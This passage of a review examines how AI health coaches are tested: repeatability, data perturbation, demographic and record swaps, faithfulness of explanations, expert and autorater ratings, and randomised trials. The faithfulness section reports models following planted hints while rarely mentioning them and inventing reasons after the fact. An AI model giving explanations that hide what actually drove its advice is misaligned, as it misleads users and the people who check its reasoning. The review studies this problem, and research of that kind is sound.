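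Coach A's advice depends on Nadia's pulse. Coach B advises almost everyone to rest, but it can seem just as personal if it mentions her pulse of 70 in every answer.

The repeat test shows how much the advice varies by chance, which is needed to interpret the other results. If a coach changes its answer in 30% of repeats with the same data and in 35% of trials with an altered reading, the alteration accounts for only about five of those 35 percentage points.

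These tests show whether advice depends on the person's data, but not whether the advice is good. For example, a coach that recommended hard runs only to people with a fever could pass them, even though its advice would be bad.

### Asking the same question again

Language models generate each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature, the model nearly always produces the most likely word. Developers choose the setting, and users of a consumer app usually can't see it.

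Lee and colleagues measured the effect on health age by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro each person's wearable data and asking for a single number, three times at each of three temperatures. In one version, the model received a broad set of readings, including blood oxygen, sleep score and heart rate variability (HRV). In the other, it received only the inputs to the researchers' own health-age formula.

They reported the typical spread between runs for the same person, and the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares differences between people with differences between runs:

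ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between runs)

An ICC of 1 means that every run gives a person the same estimate. At 0, the differences between estimates are all noise.

| Temperature | Broad data: spread | Broad data: ICC | Formula's inputs: spread | Formula's inputs: ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.35 years | 0.54 | 2.72 years | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 2.06 years | 0.30 | 3.54 years | 0.09 |
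| 1.0 | 3.37 years | 0.20 | 3.20 years | 0.11 |

With the formula's inputs and a temperature of 0.5, only about 9% of the variation in estimates came from differences between people. Averaging three runs raised the ICC to 0.23, which is still poor. Changing the temperature also shifted the estimates systematically in this version, so a developer could alter people's health ages through a setting users never see.

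The most repeatable estimates were not the most accurate. They came from the broad data at the lowest temperature, and they agreed less well with the standard measure of heart health than the estimates based on the formula's inputs.

The requested answer in the experiment was one number, so disagreement is easy to measure. Written advice can differ in wording but not in substance, so a tester has to compare what each answer recommends. Products also give answers that differ in substance. One consumer chatbot has given the same user different grades for his heart health.

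### Altering the data

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that researchers have run such tests on multiple-choice medical questions, but that no version exists for free-text advice about records kept over time. The best available evidence therefore comes from related experiments.

In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read 14 to 60 days of a person's Fitbit data, choose which of 22 pieces of sleep evidence applied to that person, and write advice based on its choices. When they removed days from the sleep records, the F1 score of those choices against a reference set fell from 0.68 with complete records to 0.60 with 10% of the days removed and 0.55 with 30% removed.

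Losing a few days of data doesn't change how a person sleeps, so good advice should stay mostly the same. In this test, losing one day in ten noticeably changed the choice of evidence, and a user who forgets to charge a watch may lose more than that. But the reference set came from a larger AI system, so the scores measure agreement with that system and don't show whether the advice got worse.

Rewording a question should not change the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested this with six language models on 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, each reworded three ways with the same clinical details. OpenBioLLM, a small biomedical model, kept its original answer least often, 49% of the time, and Google's MedGemma did so most often, 90% of the time.

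Some of that instability was ordinary randomness. When the researchers repeated each question ten times without rewording it, answer consistency was 73% for OpenBioLLM and 96% for MedGemma. Rewording still seems to have lowered consistency further, especially for OpenBioLLM. GPT-4o-mini, one of the six models tested, also wrote the rewordings, which may have affected its own result.

### Changing only who the person is

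The same method can reveal whether a system treats people differently because of their race, sex or income. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test in which a model first rates the urgency of a case that contains only clinical facts. The researchers then add a single phrase, such as a note that the patient is uninsured or needs an interpreter, and leave the symptoms, vital signs and examination findings unchanged. If the urgency rating changes by more than it does when the model rates the unchanged case again, the phrase caused the change.

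*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) adds six demographic descriptions to clinical questions, one at a time, and compares the explanations as well as the answers. Comparing explanations can detect a model that gives two patients the same answer but uses a stereotype to explain it to one of them. The study counts how often an answer changes, which doesn't show whether the original or the changed answer was right.

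Such changes do not always appear. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) tested language models on short descriptions of people with mental health conditions. Preliminary tests and earlier research had found that race and gender did not significantly affect the responses. Level of education did not affect the outcomes either, although the models mentioned it in their reasoning, often in stigmatising ways. The questions concerned attitudes to mental illness, so the result may not hold for advice on chest pain or exercise.

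Advice can change with a person's data without being biased. Sex affects the normal range of some blood tests, and a coach that suggests a walking route instead of a gym to someone with little money is taking account of their circumstances. But neither a person's sex nor their lack of money justifies telling them to wait when they have chest pain. Testers have to decide beforehand which parts of the advice should stay the same.

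### Swapping in another person's record

A swap test, which replaces one person's record with another's, is most informative when the two people are similar. Almost any coach would advise a marathon runner differently from someone recovering from surgery. It is harder to distinguish a 45-year-old woman who keeps regular hours from one who works rotating shifts when both average seven hours of sleep. If the coach recommends the same bedtime to both, it is probably using their average sleep and ignoring their sleep patterns.

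*Less Is Personal* (2026) applies this idea to personalised writing rather than health. It replaces one of a user's records with a similar record from another user, then with a record from a random user, and finally replaces the whole profile. The similar record is the strictest comparison because it keeps the topic and removes only what is specific to the user. The study also checks whether the matching procedure alone could create an apparent effect.

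Outsiders have difficulty running a controlled swap test on a commercial chatbot. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) describes an attempt to create user profiles that differed in location, browsing history and social circumstances, but the researchers could not tell which signals the systems used. A chatbot in a web browser may draw on the user's location, earlier conversations, stored memories, device or subscription tier without disclosing it. If two test accounts get different advice, the cause may be the health record, one of these signals or chance. Repeating the test from several new accounts helps rule out chance, but only the company can rule out the hidden signals.

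### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

A language model writes an explanation like any other text, by repeatedly choosing a word that fits what came before, so the explanation is not a record of the calculation that produced the advice. An explanation written after the advice only has to fit it. Reasoning written beforehand can influence the advice, but the model may also rely on something it never writes down.

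In 2023, Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with cues that the models' explanations never mentioned. *A rubric landscape* also describes a 2025 study by Arcuschin and colleagues, which found that models made up reasons after the fact for their answers to ordinary questions. The rates varied widely between models.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) used 100 medical exam questions to run similar tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. An older trick, making option B the correct answer to every sample question, no longer worked. The models wrongly chose B on the next question only 1% or 2% of the time.

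When the researchers added a direct hint stating that a particular wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in its explanation in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. Software searched the explanations for mentions of the hint and may have missed subtle ones.

This matters for health coaches because users often include a hint in the question. Someone who writes "I think I'm overtraining" may get advice to rest, with an explanation based on their heart rate variability, even though the advice came from their own suggestion. Asking again without the suggestion is a simple check.

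### "Because your heart rate variability fell"

If an AI coach recommends a rest day because the person's heart rate variability (HRV) fell, that explanation contains three claims: that HRV fell, that the fall changed the advice, and that the fall means the person needs rest. Each claim needs different evidence.

The user can check the first claim in the app. Tan and colleagues had raters make this check for 30 people's sleep records. On a five-point scale for data accuracy, the raters gave GPT Health, a commercial system, an average of 4.08 and the researchers' own small model 4.98. The raters were members of the research team and may have favoured its model, although they saw the answers in random order.

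To test whether a model's answer depends on the reasons it gives, researchers remove those reasons from the question and ask again. Bolla and colleagues had each model name the clinical facts behind its answer, then deleted those facts from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. In a similar test, Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the part of the question that supported each reasoning step, and about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

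These figures don't prove that the other reasons were false. Suppose someone's HRV is low, their pulse is high and they slept four hours. Any two of these facts might be enough for a coach to recommend rest, so removing HRV alone wouldn't change the advice even if the coach had used it. Afolabi and colleagues therefore call their figure a lower bound and propose removing several steps together.

Randomness can push the figure the other way, because an answer that would have changed even if nothing had been deleted still counts as evidence that the deleted fact mattered. In one of Bolla and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o-mini gave "DiGeorge syndrome" as a reason for its answer about a newborn with a heart defect. The case as printed never names that syndrome, so there was apparently nothing to delete, but the answer changed and the researchers counted the reason as genuine.

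The same problem makes the study's most striking result harder to interpret. Deletions changed 39.8% of incorrect answers but only 21.2% of correct ones, and the more consistently a model answered, the less its stated reasons seemed to matter. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Alternatively, easy questions may contain several clues that are each enough to answer them, while answers to hard questions may change easily whatever the researchers delete. Either way, a consistent answer doesn't show that the stated reason is the real one.

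Agreement between models doesn't show that their advice depends on the person's own data. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but their stated reasons overlapped by only 8.8%.

Explanations of personal data most often go beyond the evidence in the third claim, about what the fall means. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three small models to explain days when American college students had unusual activity, sleep or mood. The models generated 14,922 explanations. An AI judge checked each for 16 kinds of overreach, and human raters validated its judgments. The models usually described the unusual day correctly and got the order of events right, but attributed the change to stress, tiredness or social withdrawal without enough support from the data. When the models had few restrictions, the judge found a fault on 30% to 39% of the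 checks about causes.

Giving the models more data did not reliably help. The average share of checks with a fault fell in two of the three groups of students but stayed at about 17% in the third. Zhu and colleagues suggest that details such as class schedules give a model more material for a plausible explanation without showing what caused the unusual day.

Instructing the models to stay within the evidence reduced the average from 14–17% to 8–10%. The effect was strongest for GPT-5-nano and weak for Qwen-2.5-7B. Larger models may do better, but they still can't determine the cause of a low HRV reading from the reading alone.

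A stricter test of the HRV explanation would be to ask the question many times with the real HRV reading and many times with a normal one, then repeat both sets with pulse and sleep also set to normal. If the advice stays the same throughout, the HRV reading does not affect it and the explanation is wrong.

### HeartSteps: could the personalisation be chance?

An algorithm's random choices can also make it look more personalised than it is. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) developed a way to check for this in *Did we personalize?* and applied it to HeartSteps, a trial of an app that encouraged people with mildly high blood pressure to be more active. The method predates the language-model coaches now on sale, but it is still useful because it compares apparent personalisation with what chance would produce if there were nothing to learn.

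The 91 users first wore a Fitbit for a week. For the next week, the app sent activity suggestions at random, with a 25% chance at each of five times a day. A contextual bandit then took over and decided at each of those times whether to send a suggestion suited to the user's situation. It learned separately for each user from this equation:

R = usual activity in this situation + A × benefit of a suggestion in this situation + noise

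R is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, and A is 1 if the app sent a suggestion and 0 if not. The situation included the user's location, how much they had used the app, how variable their steps had recently been at that time of day, and how many prompts they had already received. Each night, the algorithm updated its estimate of the benefit. The higher the estimated probability that a suggestion would help, the more likely the algorithm was to send one, but the chance always stayed between 20% and 80%.

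For some users, the algorithm predicted a benefit almost every day for weeks. It may have learned that suggestions worked for them. But because each estimate builds on earlier data, a few afternoons that went well by chance at the start could also keep the predictions positive for a long time.

The researchers separated these explanations in five steps:

1. They calculated how often each user's forecast favoured sending a suggestion. Without any real benefit, the share should be around half. They marked users with a share of at least 90% or at most 10% as apparently personalised.
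2. They fitted the equation to each user's data and kept the leftover noise, the part of the step counts that the equation did not explain.
3. They set the benefit of a suggestion to zero and kept the user's actual situations, usual activity and noise. This created a simulated user for whom suggestions made no difference.
4. They ran the algorithm on each simulated user 500 times, with new random choices each time.
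5. They compared the real results with the simulated ones.

The main analysis covered 63 users, because the others were available for suggestions too rarely to give reliable estimates. Suggestions looked personalised for 18 of the 63. About 20% of the simulated trials produced a more extreme count, so chance alone could explain this result.

For 17 of these 18 users, the forecasts nearly always favoured sending a suggestion, and none of the 500 simulated trials had that many such users. The other user's forecasts nearly always favoured sending nothing, and every simulated trial had more than one user like this. The combined count hid this pattern because chance alone tended to produce users whose forecasts favoured sending nothing.

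The researchers also compared each of the 18 users with their own 500 simulations. Chance was unlikely to explain the apparent personalisation for 13 users, but it could well have done so for the other five.

To find out whether the algorithm had learned to adapt to circumstances, they repeated the procedure with only one circumstance's effect set to zero.

| Circumstance | Users analysed | Users for whom it appeared to matter | Compared with 500 simulated trials |
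|---|---|---|---|
| How variable recent steps were at that time of day | 60 | 39 | More than in any trial |
| At home or work, or elsewhere | 12 | 7 | More than in any trial |
| How much the user had used the app | 43 | 4 | No more than chance would produce |

The designers had expected app use to be helpful, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that they reconsider how they measure app use. The results for step variability and location are better evidence that the timing is tailored to the user. If a user's forecast is positive in every situation, a simple rule to send suggestions most of the time could work about as well.

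The method assumes that the equation describes users correctly. It also treats nearly all their circumstances as fixed, although a suggestion may change where someone goes or how much they use the app. Ghosh and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. It tests whether the algorithm learned something about its users, not whether the app made them more active.

Developers could use a similar comparison to test a language-model coach. They could shuffle health records among users, generate advice from the wrong records, and count how often the advice still looks tailored to the person who receives it.

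## Examinations and expert ratings of AI coaches

Advice based on a person's own data can still be bad. Developers mostly test a language-model coach's advice by giving the coach examination questions or asking experts to rate its answers. These tests are quick and put nobody at risk, but they measure what the coach knows and how good its answers seem to experts, which may differ from what happens to people who follow the advice.

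Most studies combine several of the following methods. A rubric is a marking scheme with a list of criteria.

| Method | What researchers do | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Examination questions | Give the model multiple-choice questions meant for doctors or trainers | Whether it knows the facts and can apply them when the question supplies the details |
| Synthetic cases | Invent a person, or generate realistic sensor data, and ask for advice | How the model handles a situation for which the researchers have agreed on a good answer |
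| Rubric scored by experts | Ask professionals to mark each answer against the criteria | Whether the answer meets professional standards on paper |
| Rubric scored by another model | Give the criteria to a second language model, called an autorater or judge | How experts would probably have marked the answer, if the autorater imitates them well |

### PH-LLM, a model trained on experts' answers

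PH-LLM (Personal Health Large Language Model) is a version of Google's Gemini Ultra 1.0 with extra training in sleep and fitness. *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model* (Cosentino, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2024) describes its development. *A personal health large language model for sleep and fitness coaching* (Belyaeva, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports the results. Google has long since replaced Gemini Ultra 1.0, so the scores describe an outdated model, but later studies have reused the examination questions.

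Six sleep specialists and seven athletic trainers helped create 857 case studies, 507 on sleep and 350 on fitness, using the records of Fitbit users who had agreed to take part in research. Each sleep case held up to 29 days of bedtimes, sleep stages and similar data, and an expert explained what the data showed, what might have caused it and what the person should do. Each fitness case covered 30 days of training, sleep and heart data, and an expert rated the person's readiness to exercise from 1 to 5. The researchers invented the fitness users' self-reports of readiness and muscle soreness.

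For 757 of the 857 cases, Gemini drafted the answers and experts corrected them. The researchers used these cases to train PH-LLM and choose its best version. For the other 100, experts wrote the answers from scratch. The comparison between PH-LLM and human experts therefore covers only these 100 cases.

The experts marked three answers to each of those cases: one by another expert, one by PH-LLM and one by Gemini without the extra training. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 15 questions.

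| Test | Gemini Ultra 1.0 | PH-LLM | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep cases, average mark out of 5 | 4.51 | 4.61 | 4.75 |
| Sleep medicine examination | 77% | 79% | 76% |
| Fitness examination | 88% | 88% | 71% |

On the sleep cases, the extra training closed about 40% of the gap between Gemini and the experts. On the fitness cases, neither model's marks differed significantly from the experts', so there was little room for the training to help. But most answers got marks near the top of the scale, which Cosentino and colleagues acknowledge made them hard to tell apart, so the similar marks do not prove that the models were as good as the fitness experts.

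Training raised the marks for describing the data and suggesting causes, but it did not significantly improve the sleep recommendations, which the experts themselves found the hardest part to write. The data didn't include details of a person's job or family, and a regular bedtime is poor advice for someone on rotating shifts. One clinician expected that whatever he or she recommended, another expert would object. When experts disagree about the right advice, a high mark from one of them is weaker evidence that the advice is good.

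The claim that PH-LLM beat experts in examinations is also based on few people. Five sleep specialists answered 204 of the 629 sleep questions, and five trainers took the fitness examination. The 2024 version of the study used 99 fitness questions, but Heydari and colleagues say the published version used 542. PH-LLM got 57% right on the hardest third of the sleep questions.

Experts who read whole answers found faults that an examination could not reveal. One trainer described being pleased with a section and then finding that the next one contradicted it. Experts also said the model sometimes failed to detect that a person was sleeping too little or losing fitness.

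### PHIA, which writes code

PH-LLM read tables of daily figures and averages that other software had prepared, but PHIA (Personal Health Insights Agent), another Google system, does its own calculations. Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues introduced PHIA in *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights Using Large Language Model Agents* (2024), and *Nature Communications* published the work in 2026.

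PHIA works in a loop. The language model writes a plan, runs code or searches the web, reads the result and plans its next step. If a user asks whether they sleep better after exercise, it might count the nights with usable data, compare nights after active and inactive days, and then look up how large a difference would matter. Of the two simpler systems in the study, one read the data as a table of text, and the other wrote code only once and could not revise it.

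The researchers tested PHIA on 4,000 factual questions, such as a user's average step count over the past week. Software could calculate the exact answers, so no human had to mark PHIA's responses. PHIA got just over 84% right. The marking was strict (if the answer was 2.54, 2.53 counted as wrong), but PHIA still missed nearly one in six questions.

Another 172 questions had no single right answer, such as "How can I improve my fitness?" Thirty were deliberately problematic, including one about whether not eating makes the stomach look better. At least three people familiar with wearable data marked each response without knowing which system had produced it. PHIA responded accurately to just over 83% of the questions.

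The test covered many questions but only four users, all of them artificial. To protect privacy, the researchers trained a model on the records of 30,000 people, used it to generate 56 artificial users with realistic gaps in their data, and chose four of these for the evaluation. A system could do well on those four and still do poorly on a user with unusual sleep patterns or a long break in their records.

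The raters also had little experience with code, so Gemini translated PHIA's programs into plain English for them. If the translation described what the code was meant to do instead of what it did, the raters could have missed an error.

### The personal health agent

Heydari and colleagues ran a much larger evaluation of the personal health agent, Google's system with specialists in data analysis, health knowledge and coaching. They tested each specialist separately and then the whole system, in 11 tasks that took 1,350 hours and produced more than 7,000 human annotations.

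Many of the tests used the records of 50 people, drawn from a group of 1,165 who had shared Fitbit data, blood test results and questionnaire answers. With clinicians' help, the researchers identified the ten most common health profiles in the group and picked five people at random for each.

**The data specialist** had to plan an analysis for questions such as "Am I getting more fit?" Ten data scientists marked sample plans against a 26-item rubric, and the researchers used their marks to develop and check an automated rater, which then scored the specialist. The specialist averaged 75.6%, compared with 53.7% for Gemini alone. The largest gain was in checking whether there was enough data. Gemini alone almost never did this, and the specialist still failed to do it a third of the time.

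The specialist then had to turn plans into working code. It passed 75.5% of 173 tests on the first attempt, compared with 58.4% for Gemini alone. Allowing up to five attempts raised the specialist's pass rate to 79.0%, so about one test in five still failed. A user reading a fluent answer could not easily tell when the code had failed.

**The health specialist** read 2,000 people's descriptions of their symptoms and listed possible diagnoses. Its first choice matched the diagnosis the person reported in 46.1% of cases, 4.7 percentage points more than an earlier diagnostic system. Another Gemini model decided whether the diagnoses matched.

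Five doctors also compared health summaries that the specialist and plain Gemini wrote from 30 people's questionnaires, wearable data and laboratory results. They rated 65% of the specialist's summaries useful or very useful, compared with 30% of Gemini's. They judged 96.4% of the specialist's summaries comprehensive, compared with 64.2% of Gemini's.

The doctors saw no or minimal potential for harm in 83% of the specialist's summaries, mild potential harm in 15%, and moderate to severe potential harm in 2%. Nobody in the study relied on a summary, so the doctors were judging what could happen if someone did. They did not rate summaries written by other doctors, so it is unclear how a human would have compared. The sample was also too small to measure rare dangers. Even if the doctors had found no serious problems in 30 independent summaries, the true rate of serious problems could have been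 almost 10%.

**The coaching specialist** talked with 31 people about health concerns they chose from a list. The participants preferred it to a plain Gemini coach on five of six coaching themes, but only the difference in active listening was statistically significant. Three professionals who read the transcripts preferred it on all six themes.

In the test of the whole system, 45 people held live conversations with three versions. In the first, the specialists worked together. In the second, they answered separately and a coordinating program combined their replies. The third was PHIA, which the researchers had rebuilt on Gemini 2.0. Three professional health coaches then read the conversations. Neither the participants nor the coaches knew which version was which.

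| Who ranked the systems | Chose the personal health agent as best overall | Chose the separate specialists | Chose PHIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 users | 46.7% | 28.9% | 24.4% |
| 3 health coaches | 66.7% | 20.7% | 12.6% |

These preferences don't account for speed, because the researchers added random delays to all three systems in the live conversations and told participants to ignore the wait. In a separate test, the personal health agent took an average of 205 seconds per response, compared with 36 for PHIA. At home, some people might prefer the faster answer.

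### Why experts saw larger differences than users

Experts scored the personal health agent 17.1% higher than the other two systems on average, while users scored it 4.6% higher. Heydari and colleagues argue that experts notice important faults that users miss. For example, a coach may know that advice is likely to fail if the system gives it before asking about a person's obstacles, even if the conversation felt pleasant.

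Some of the gap may come from how the researchers chose the criteria. They interviewed 11 health professionals about good coaching, drew six themes from the interviews and built the coaching specialist around those themes. Three of the same professionals later marked its conversations against the themes. They didn't know which system they were reading, but they could still reward the style of coaching they had recommended.

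Users may also be the better judges of some qualities. Professionals thought the coaching specialist was better at empowering users in 69.9% of comparisons, but users chose it only 48.4% of the time, which is close to chance. Although a professional can judge whether an exercise plan suits someone with heart disease, the user knows whether the conversation made them feel more in control.

### A benchmark of longevity advice

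Researchers outside the large AI companies have also built tests. Jarchow, Bobrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations*, tested language models' advice on treatments and habits meant to extend healthy life, such as fasting, exercise and supplements. They invented 25 people, each with a medical profile and a question. In one case, a slightly overweight man of 52 who eats badly and rarely exercises asks whether he should eat less. Four doctors reviewed the cases and the notes on what a good answer should contain.

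Each of the 25 cases came in eight versions, which varied in whether the introduction was short or long, whether the medical facts were in a list or a paragraph, and whether there was an irrelevant remark. The researchers combined these versions with five sets of instructions to the model, which gave 1,000 test cases. Seven models answered each test case four times with extra research material and four times without it, for a total of 56,000 responses.

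GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, judged whether each response met five requirements. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and reflect how often it judged that responses met them. They are for the strongest and weakest models overall, without the extra material.

| Requirement | What a good answer does | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Covers everything relevant to the person and the treatment | 0.85 | 0.28 |
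| Correctness | Agrees with the medical evidence | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Usefulness | Addresses what the person wants to know | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Explainability | Gives reasons the person can follow | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Safety | Takes possible harm into account | 0.99 | 0.89 |

In their supplementary material, Jarchow and colleagues give an example of an incorrect answer that recommends 250 milligrams a day of the dietary supplement spermidine, when the evidence supports 2 to 10. GPT-4o scored much higher for explaining its advice than for getting it right, so a clear explanation was weak evidence that the advice was correct. A high safety score can also be misleading, because a model that never recommends anything, even exercise, avoids direct harm but doesn't help.

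More detailed instructions made the most difference for models in the middle of the ranking, raising their scores by up to 0.18. The shortest version told the model only to end with "Yes" or "No", while longer ones gave it the role of an adviser or listed the five requirements. Listing the requirements helped, but adding their definitions generally brought no further gain. GPT-4o did well even with the shortest version. A test result therefore applies to a model together with its instructions, and a company can change the instructions without changing the model.

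Software found the extra material by searching a database of about 18,000 research papers, then added it to the question. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to fill gaps in a model's knowledge. It raised Qwen 2.5 14B's comprehensiveness score from 0.42 to 0.56 but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.85 to 0.76. Jarchow and colleagues suggest that irrelevant passages may have interfered with the models' answers. They tried only one form of retrieval, so a better search might help.

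Five of the young and middle-aged profiles included signs of a possible hormonal disorder, such as an underactive thyroid. A good answer would address that possibility before recommending a longevity treatment. The models handled these cases worse than the cases of older people with common heart, bone or muscle diseases. This is a serious weakness in a coach, because someone who asks how to lose weight may not know that an illness is causing the weight gain.

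The researchers tested the models between February and August 2025, and companies have since released newer ones. The exact scores are therefore out of date, but the test cases and software are public, so anyone can repeat the benchmark.

### How reliable automated marking is

GPT-4o mini was both the judge and one of the seven models in the longevity benchmark. It scored GPT-4o's answers higher than its own on every requirement, but it could still have been biased towards a style common to OpenAI's models. One person, Jarchow, checked the scoring by making 1,000 judgements on a sample of answers. Agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.63 for safety, where an error could matter most, to 0.81 for correctness. Jarchow had also drafted the cases and the notes that the judge used, so someone with no part in the project might have agreed with it less.

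The autorater for the personal health agent's data specialist had an intraclass correlation of 0.838 with experts, which is high. But the version of this measure that Heydari and colleagues used is unaffected by constant differences between raters. If experts gave three plans 40, 60 and 80 points and an autorater gave them 55, 75 and 95, the correlation would be 1, even though every autorater score was 15 points too high. The result is therefore better evidence that the specialist outperformed plain Gemini than that its score should be exactly 75.6%.

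An autorater's scores can also depend on the order, formatting, length or source of the answers. If developers repeatedly choose the version of a coach that an autorater scores highest, they may select for those features instead of better advice. Cosentino and colleagues used trained autoraters to narrow down versions of PH-LLM, but had experts rate the final one. Their best autoraters agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

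### What ratings leave out

*Evaluation Strategies for Large Language Model-Based Models in Exercise and Health Coaching* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies published between March 2023 and July 2025. Sixteen used human ratings, but fewer than half of the 20 reported how well their raters agreed. The reviewers scored each study out of five for using a realistic setting, real users' data, established questionnaires, a measure of agreement between raters, and a comparison with another system or a human. The median score was 2.5, and about half the studies scored only one or two.

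None of the 20 studies measured long-term outcomes, such as lasting changes in behaviour or fitness. The reviewers left out commercial coaches because the companies that make them had published too little technical information, so those companies may have done better tests in private. The reviewers devised the five-point score themselves, and nobody has validated it.

Expert raters judge text, a weakness that Lai and colleagues found across the field. An expert can say that a sleep plan is sensible, but only a trial can show whether people who receive it sleep better. The same limit applies to Lee and colleagues' test of plans with health-age projections, because coaches said which plans they preferred but nobody followed the plans. Heydari and colleagues say that their evaluation provides evidence of good conversations and short-term results, but not of lasting changes in behaviour or health.

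The 45 users in their main test were also role-playing. Each received another person's health records, life story and goals, and talked to the systems as that person. The researchers matched users to characters with similar health conditions, which made the conversations more realistic. But someone playing a shift worker with diabetes doesn't work those shifts, and may approve of a bedtime that the real person couldn't keep. The researchers acknowledge this and call for studies in which people respond as themselves.

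Missing facts about a person's life are also a problem for the models. *Assessment of Recommendations Provided to Athletes Regarding Sleep Education* tested GPT-4o and Gemini on sleep advice. When GPT-4o received the most detailed description of the athlete, its advice received eight ratings above the neutral midpoint, three neutral ratings and two below. The models largely overlooked family commitments, which can determine whether a person can follow the advice.

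Average scores can also hide rare but dangerous answers. If 99 answers out of 100 score five points and one that tells someone to double their insulin scores one point, the average is still 4.96. Developers therefore need to report the worst answers as well as the average, especially for a product that will answer millions of questions.

PH-LLM, PHIA and the personal health agent all come from teams led by Google researchers, who built the systems, chose the criteria and recruited the raters. Hiding which system wrote an answer limits bias in the marks, but the criteria could still favour the researchers' own systems. In the PH-LLM study, each expert marked all three answers to a case and might have recognised the human-written one by its style. Heydari and colleagues have released their software, benchmark and 50 test profiles, so outsiders can check the results with different criteria.

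### The developers' case for rating before release

Developers have good reasons to rate an AI coach's answers before anyone relies on them. Testers can ask risky questions, such as how to fast, and check whether the advice is dangerous. It would be wrong to find this out by letting people follow it. Ratings are also much quicker than a trial, and a company may replace the underlying model before a year-long study ends.

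Detailed rubrics can also show developers what to fix. Both users and experts thought plain Gemini was slightly better than the coaching specialist at measuring progress, so Heydari and colleagues improved that part before adding the specialist to the full system. They could not have identified the fault as precisely from an overall score or a trial that found no benefit.

Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* describes several checks on the coach Google sells: an advisory panel of health experts, work with professional fitness coaches, feedback from thousands of users in research studies, and continuing validation.

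In *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, company researchers Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues (2025) propose five criteria: safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation. Rather than relying on ratings alone, they combine scores from general raters, clinicians and automated raters with deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers, followed by a gradual release. They applied this approach to Insights Explorer, an experimental Fitbit chatbot that more than 13,000 people agreed to try, and found problems that the initial tests had missed. An expanded version could write code for harder calculations, remember earlier conversations and explain why it couldn't answer a question instead of giving a standard refusal.

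## Randomised trials: whether people who get the advice do better

To find out whether advice helps, researchers must compare people who get it with people who don't. In a randomised trial, they choose who gets the advice at random. If the groups are large, they will be similar in age, motivation and illness at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the advice.

Without a comparison group, almost any health app can look effective. In PEARL, a trial of walking prompts that Google researchers ran in 2024, the most successful group walked 676 more steps a day in the first month than in the month before. Researchers who looked only at that group would have attributed the whole increase to the prompts, but people who got no prompts also walked 390 more steps a day than the month before. They had volunteered for a study about walking and knew that someone was counting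 their steps, and for some of them winter was ending.

### What the comparison group decides

The same app can succeed in one trial and fail in another because the trials compare it with different things.

| What the other group gets | What a difference between the groups shows |
|---|---|
| No advice, or usual care | Whether the whole package works, including the device, the reminders and the attention |
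| The same device without personal readings | Whether seeing one's own data helps |
| Generic or randomly chosen advice | Whether fitting the advice to the person helps |
| A human coach | Whether software can do the coach's job |

The trial *Oura Ring Behavioral Feedback Intervention for Alcohol Reduction in Young Adults* separated the effect of seeing the ring's readings from the effect of wearing it. All 60 participants wore an Oura ring for six weeks, but only half could see their own sleep and heart data in the app. The others saw general wellness tips.

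Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, reviewed 37 studies of programs that adapt their prompts to a person's current state. The effects were smaller when the comparison group also had a digital tool. Four of the randomised trials in the review give an idea of the range:

| Participants | Comparison group | People | Difference in daily steps |
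|---|---|---|---|
| Older Latino adults in the US | Educational video | 39 | +1,327 |
| American adults with high blood pressure | Fitbit and blood-pressure monitor | 602 | +489 |
| Young adult cancer survivors in the US | Fitbit, scales and a website | 280 | +371 |
| Dutch adults of low socioeconomic status | App that only counted steps | 176 | −202 (not statistically significant) |

These trials also differed in their participants and programs, so the comparison group can't explain the whole pattern. Yang and colleagues pooled the step results they could combine and found an average gain of 534 steps a day, with a 95% interval from −79 to 1,147, which is compatible with a large benefit or none.

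Even a very large study can leave the value of personalisation untested. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a system in Singapore that used a neural network to choose activity messages. The study had more than 84,000 participants, according to the commentary *Is it Time to Better Harness Artificial Intelligence for Improving Lifestyle Behaviours?* Over 12 weeks, one group that received messages averaged 3,088 steps a day, compared with 2,909 for similar people who received none. In a second group, the gain was 1.9%. Nobody received randomly chosen messages, so the study can't show whether the neural network's choices worked any better.

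People who opened more of the messages also walked more. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because active people may be more interested in messages about activity.

### PEARL: adaptive prompts against random ones

PEARL, reported in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), included the comparison that the Singapore study lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 13,463 American Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. All were adults who said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day, and none were paid to take part.

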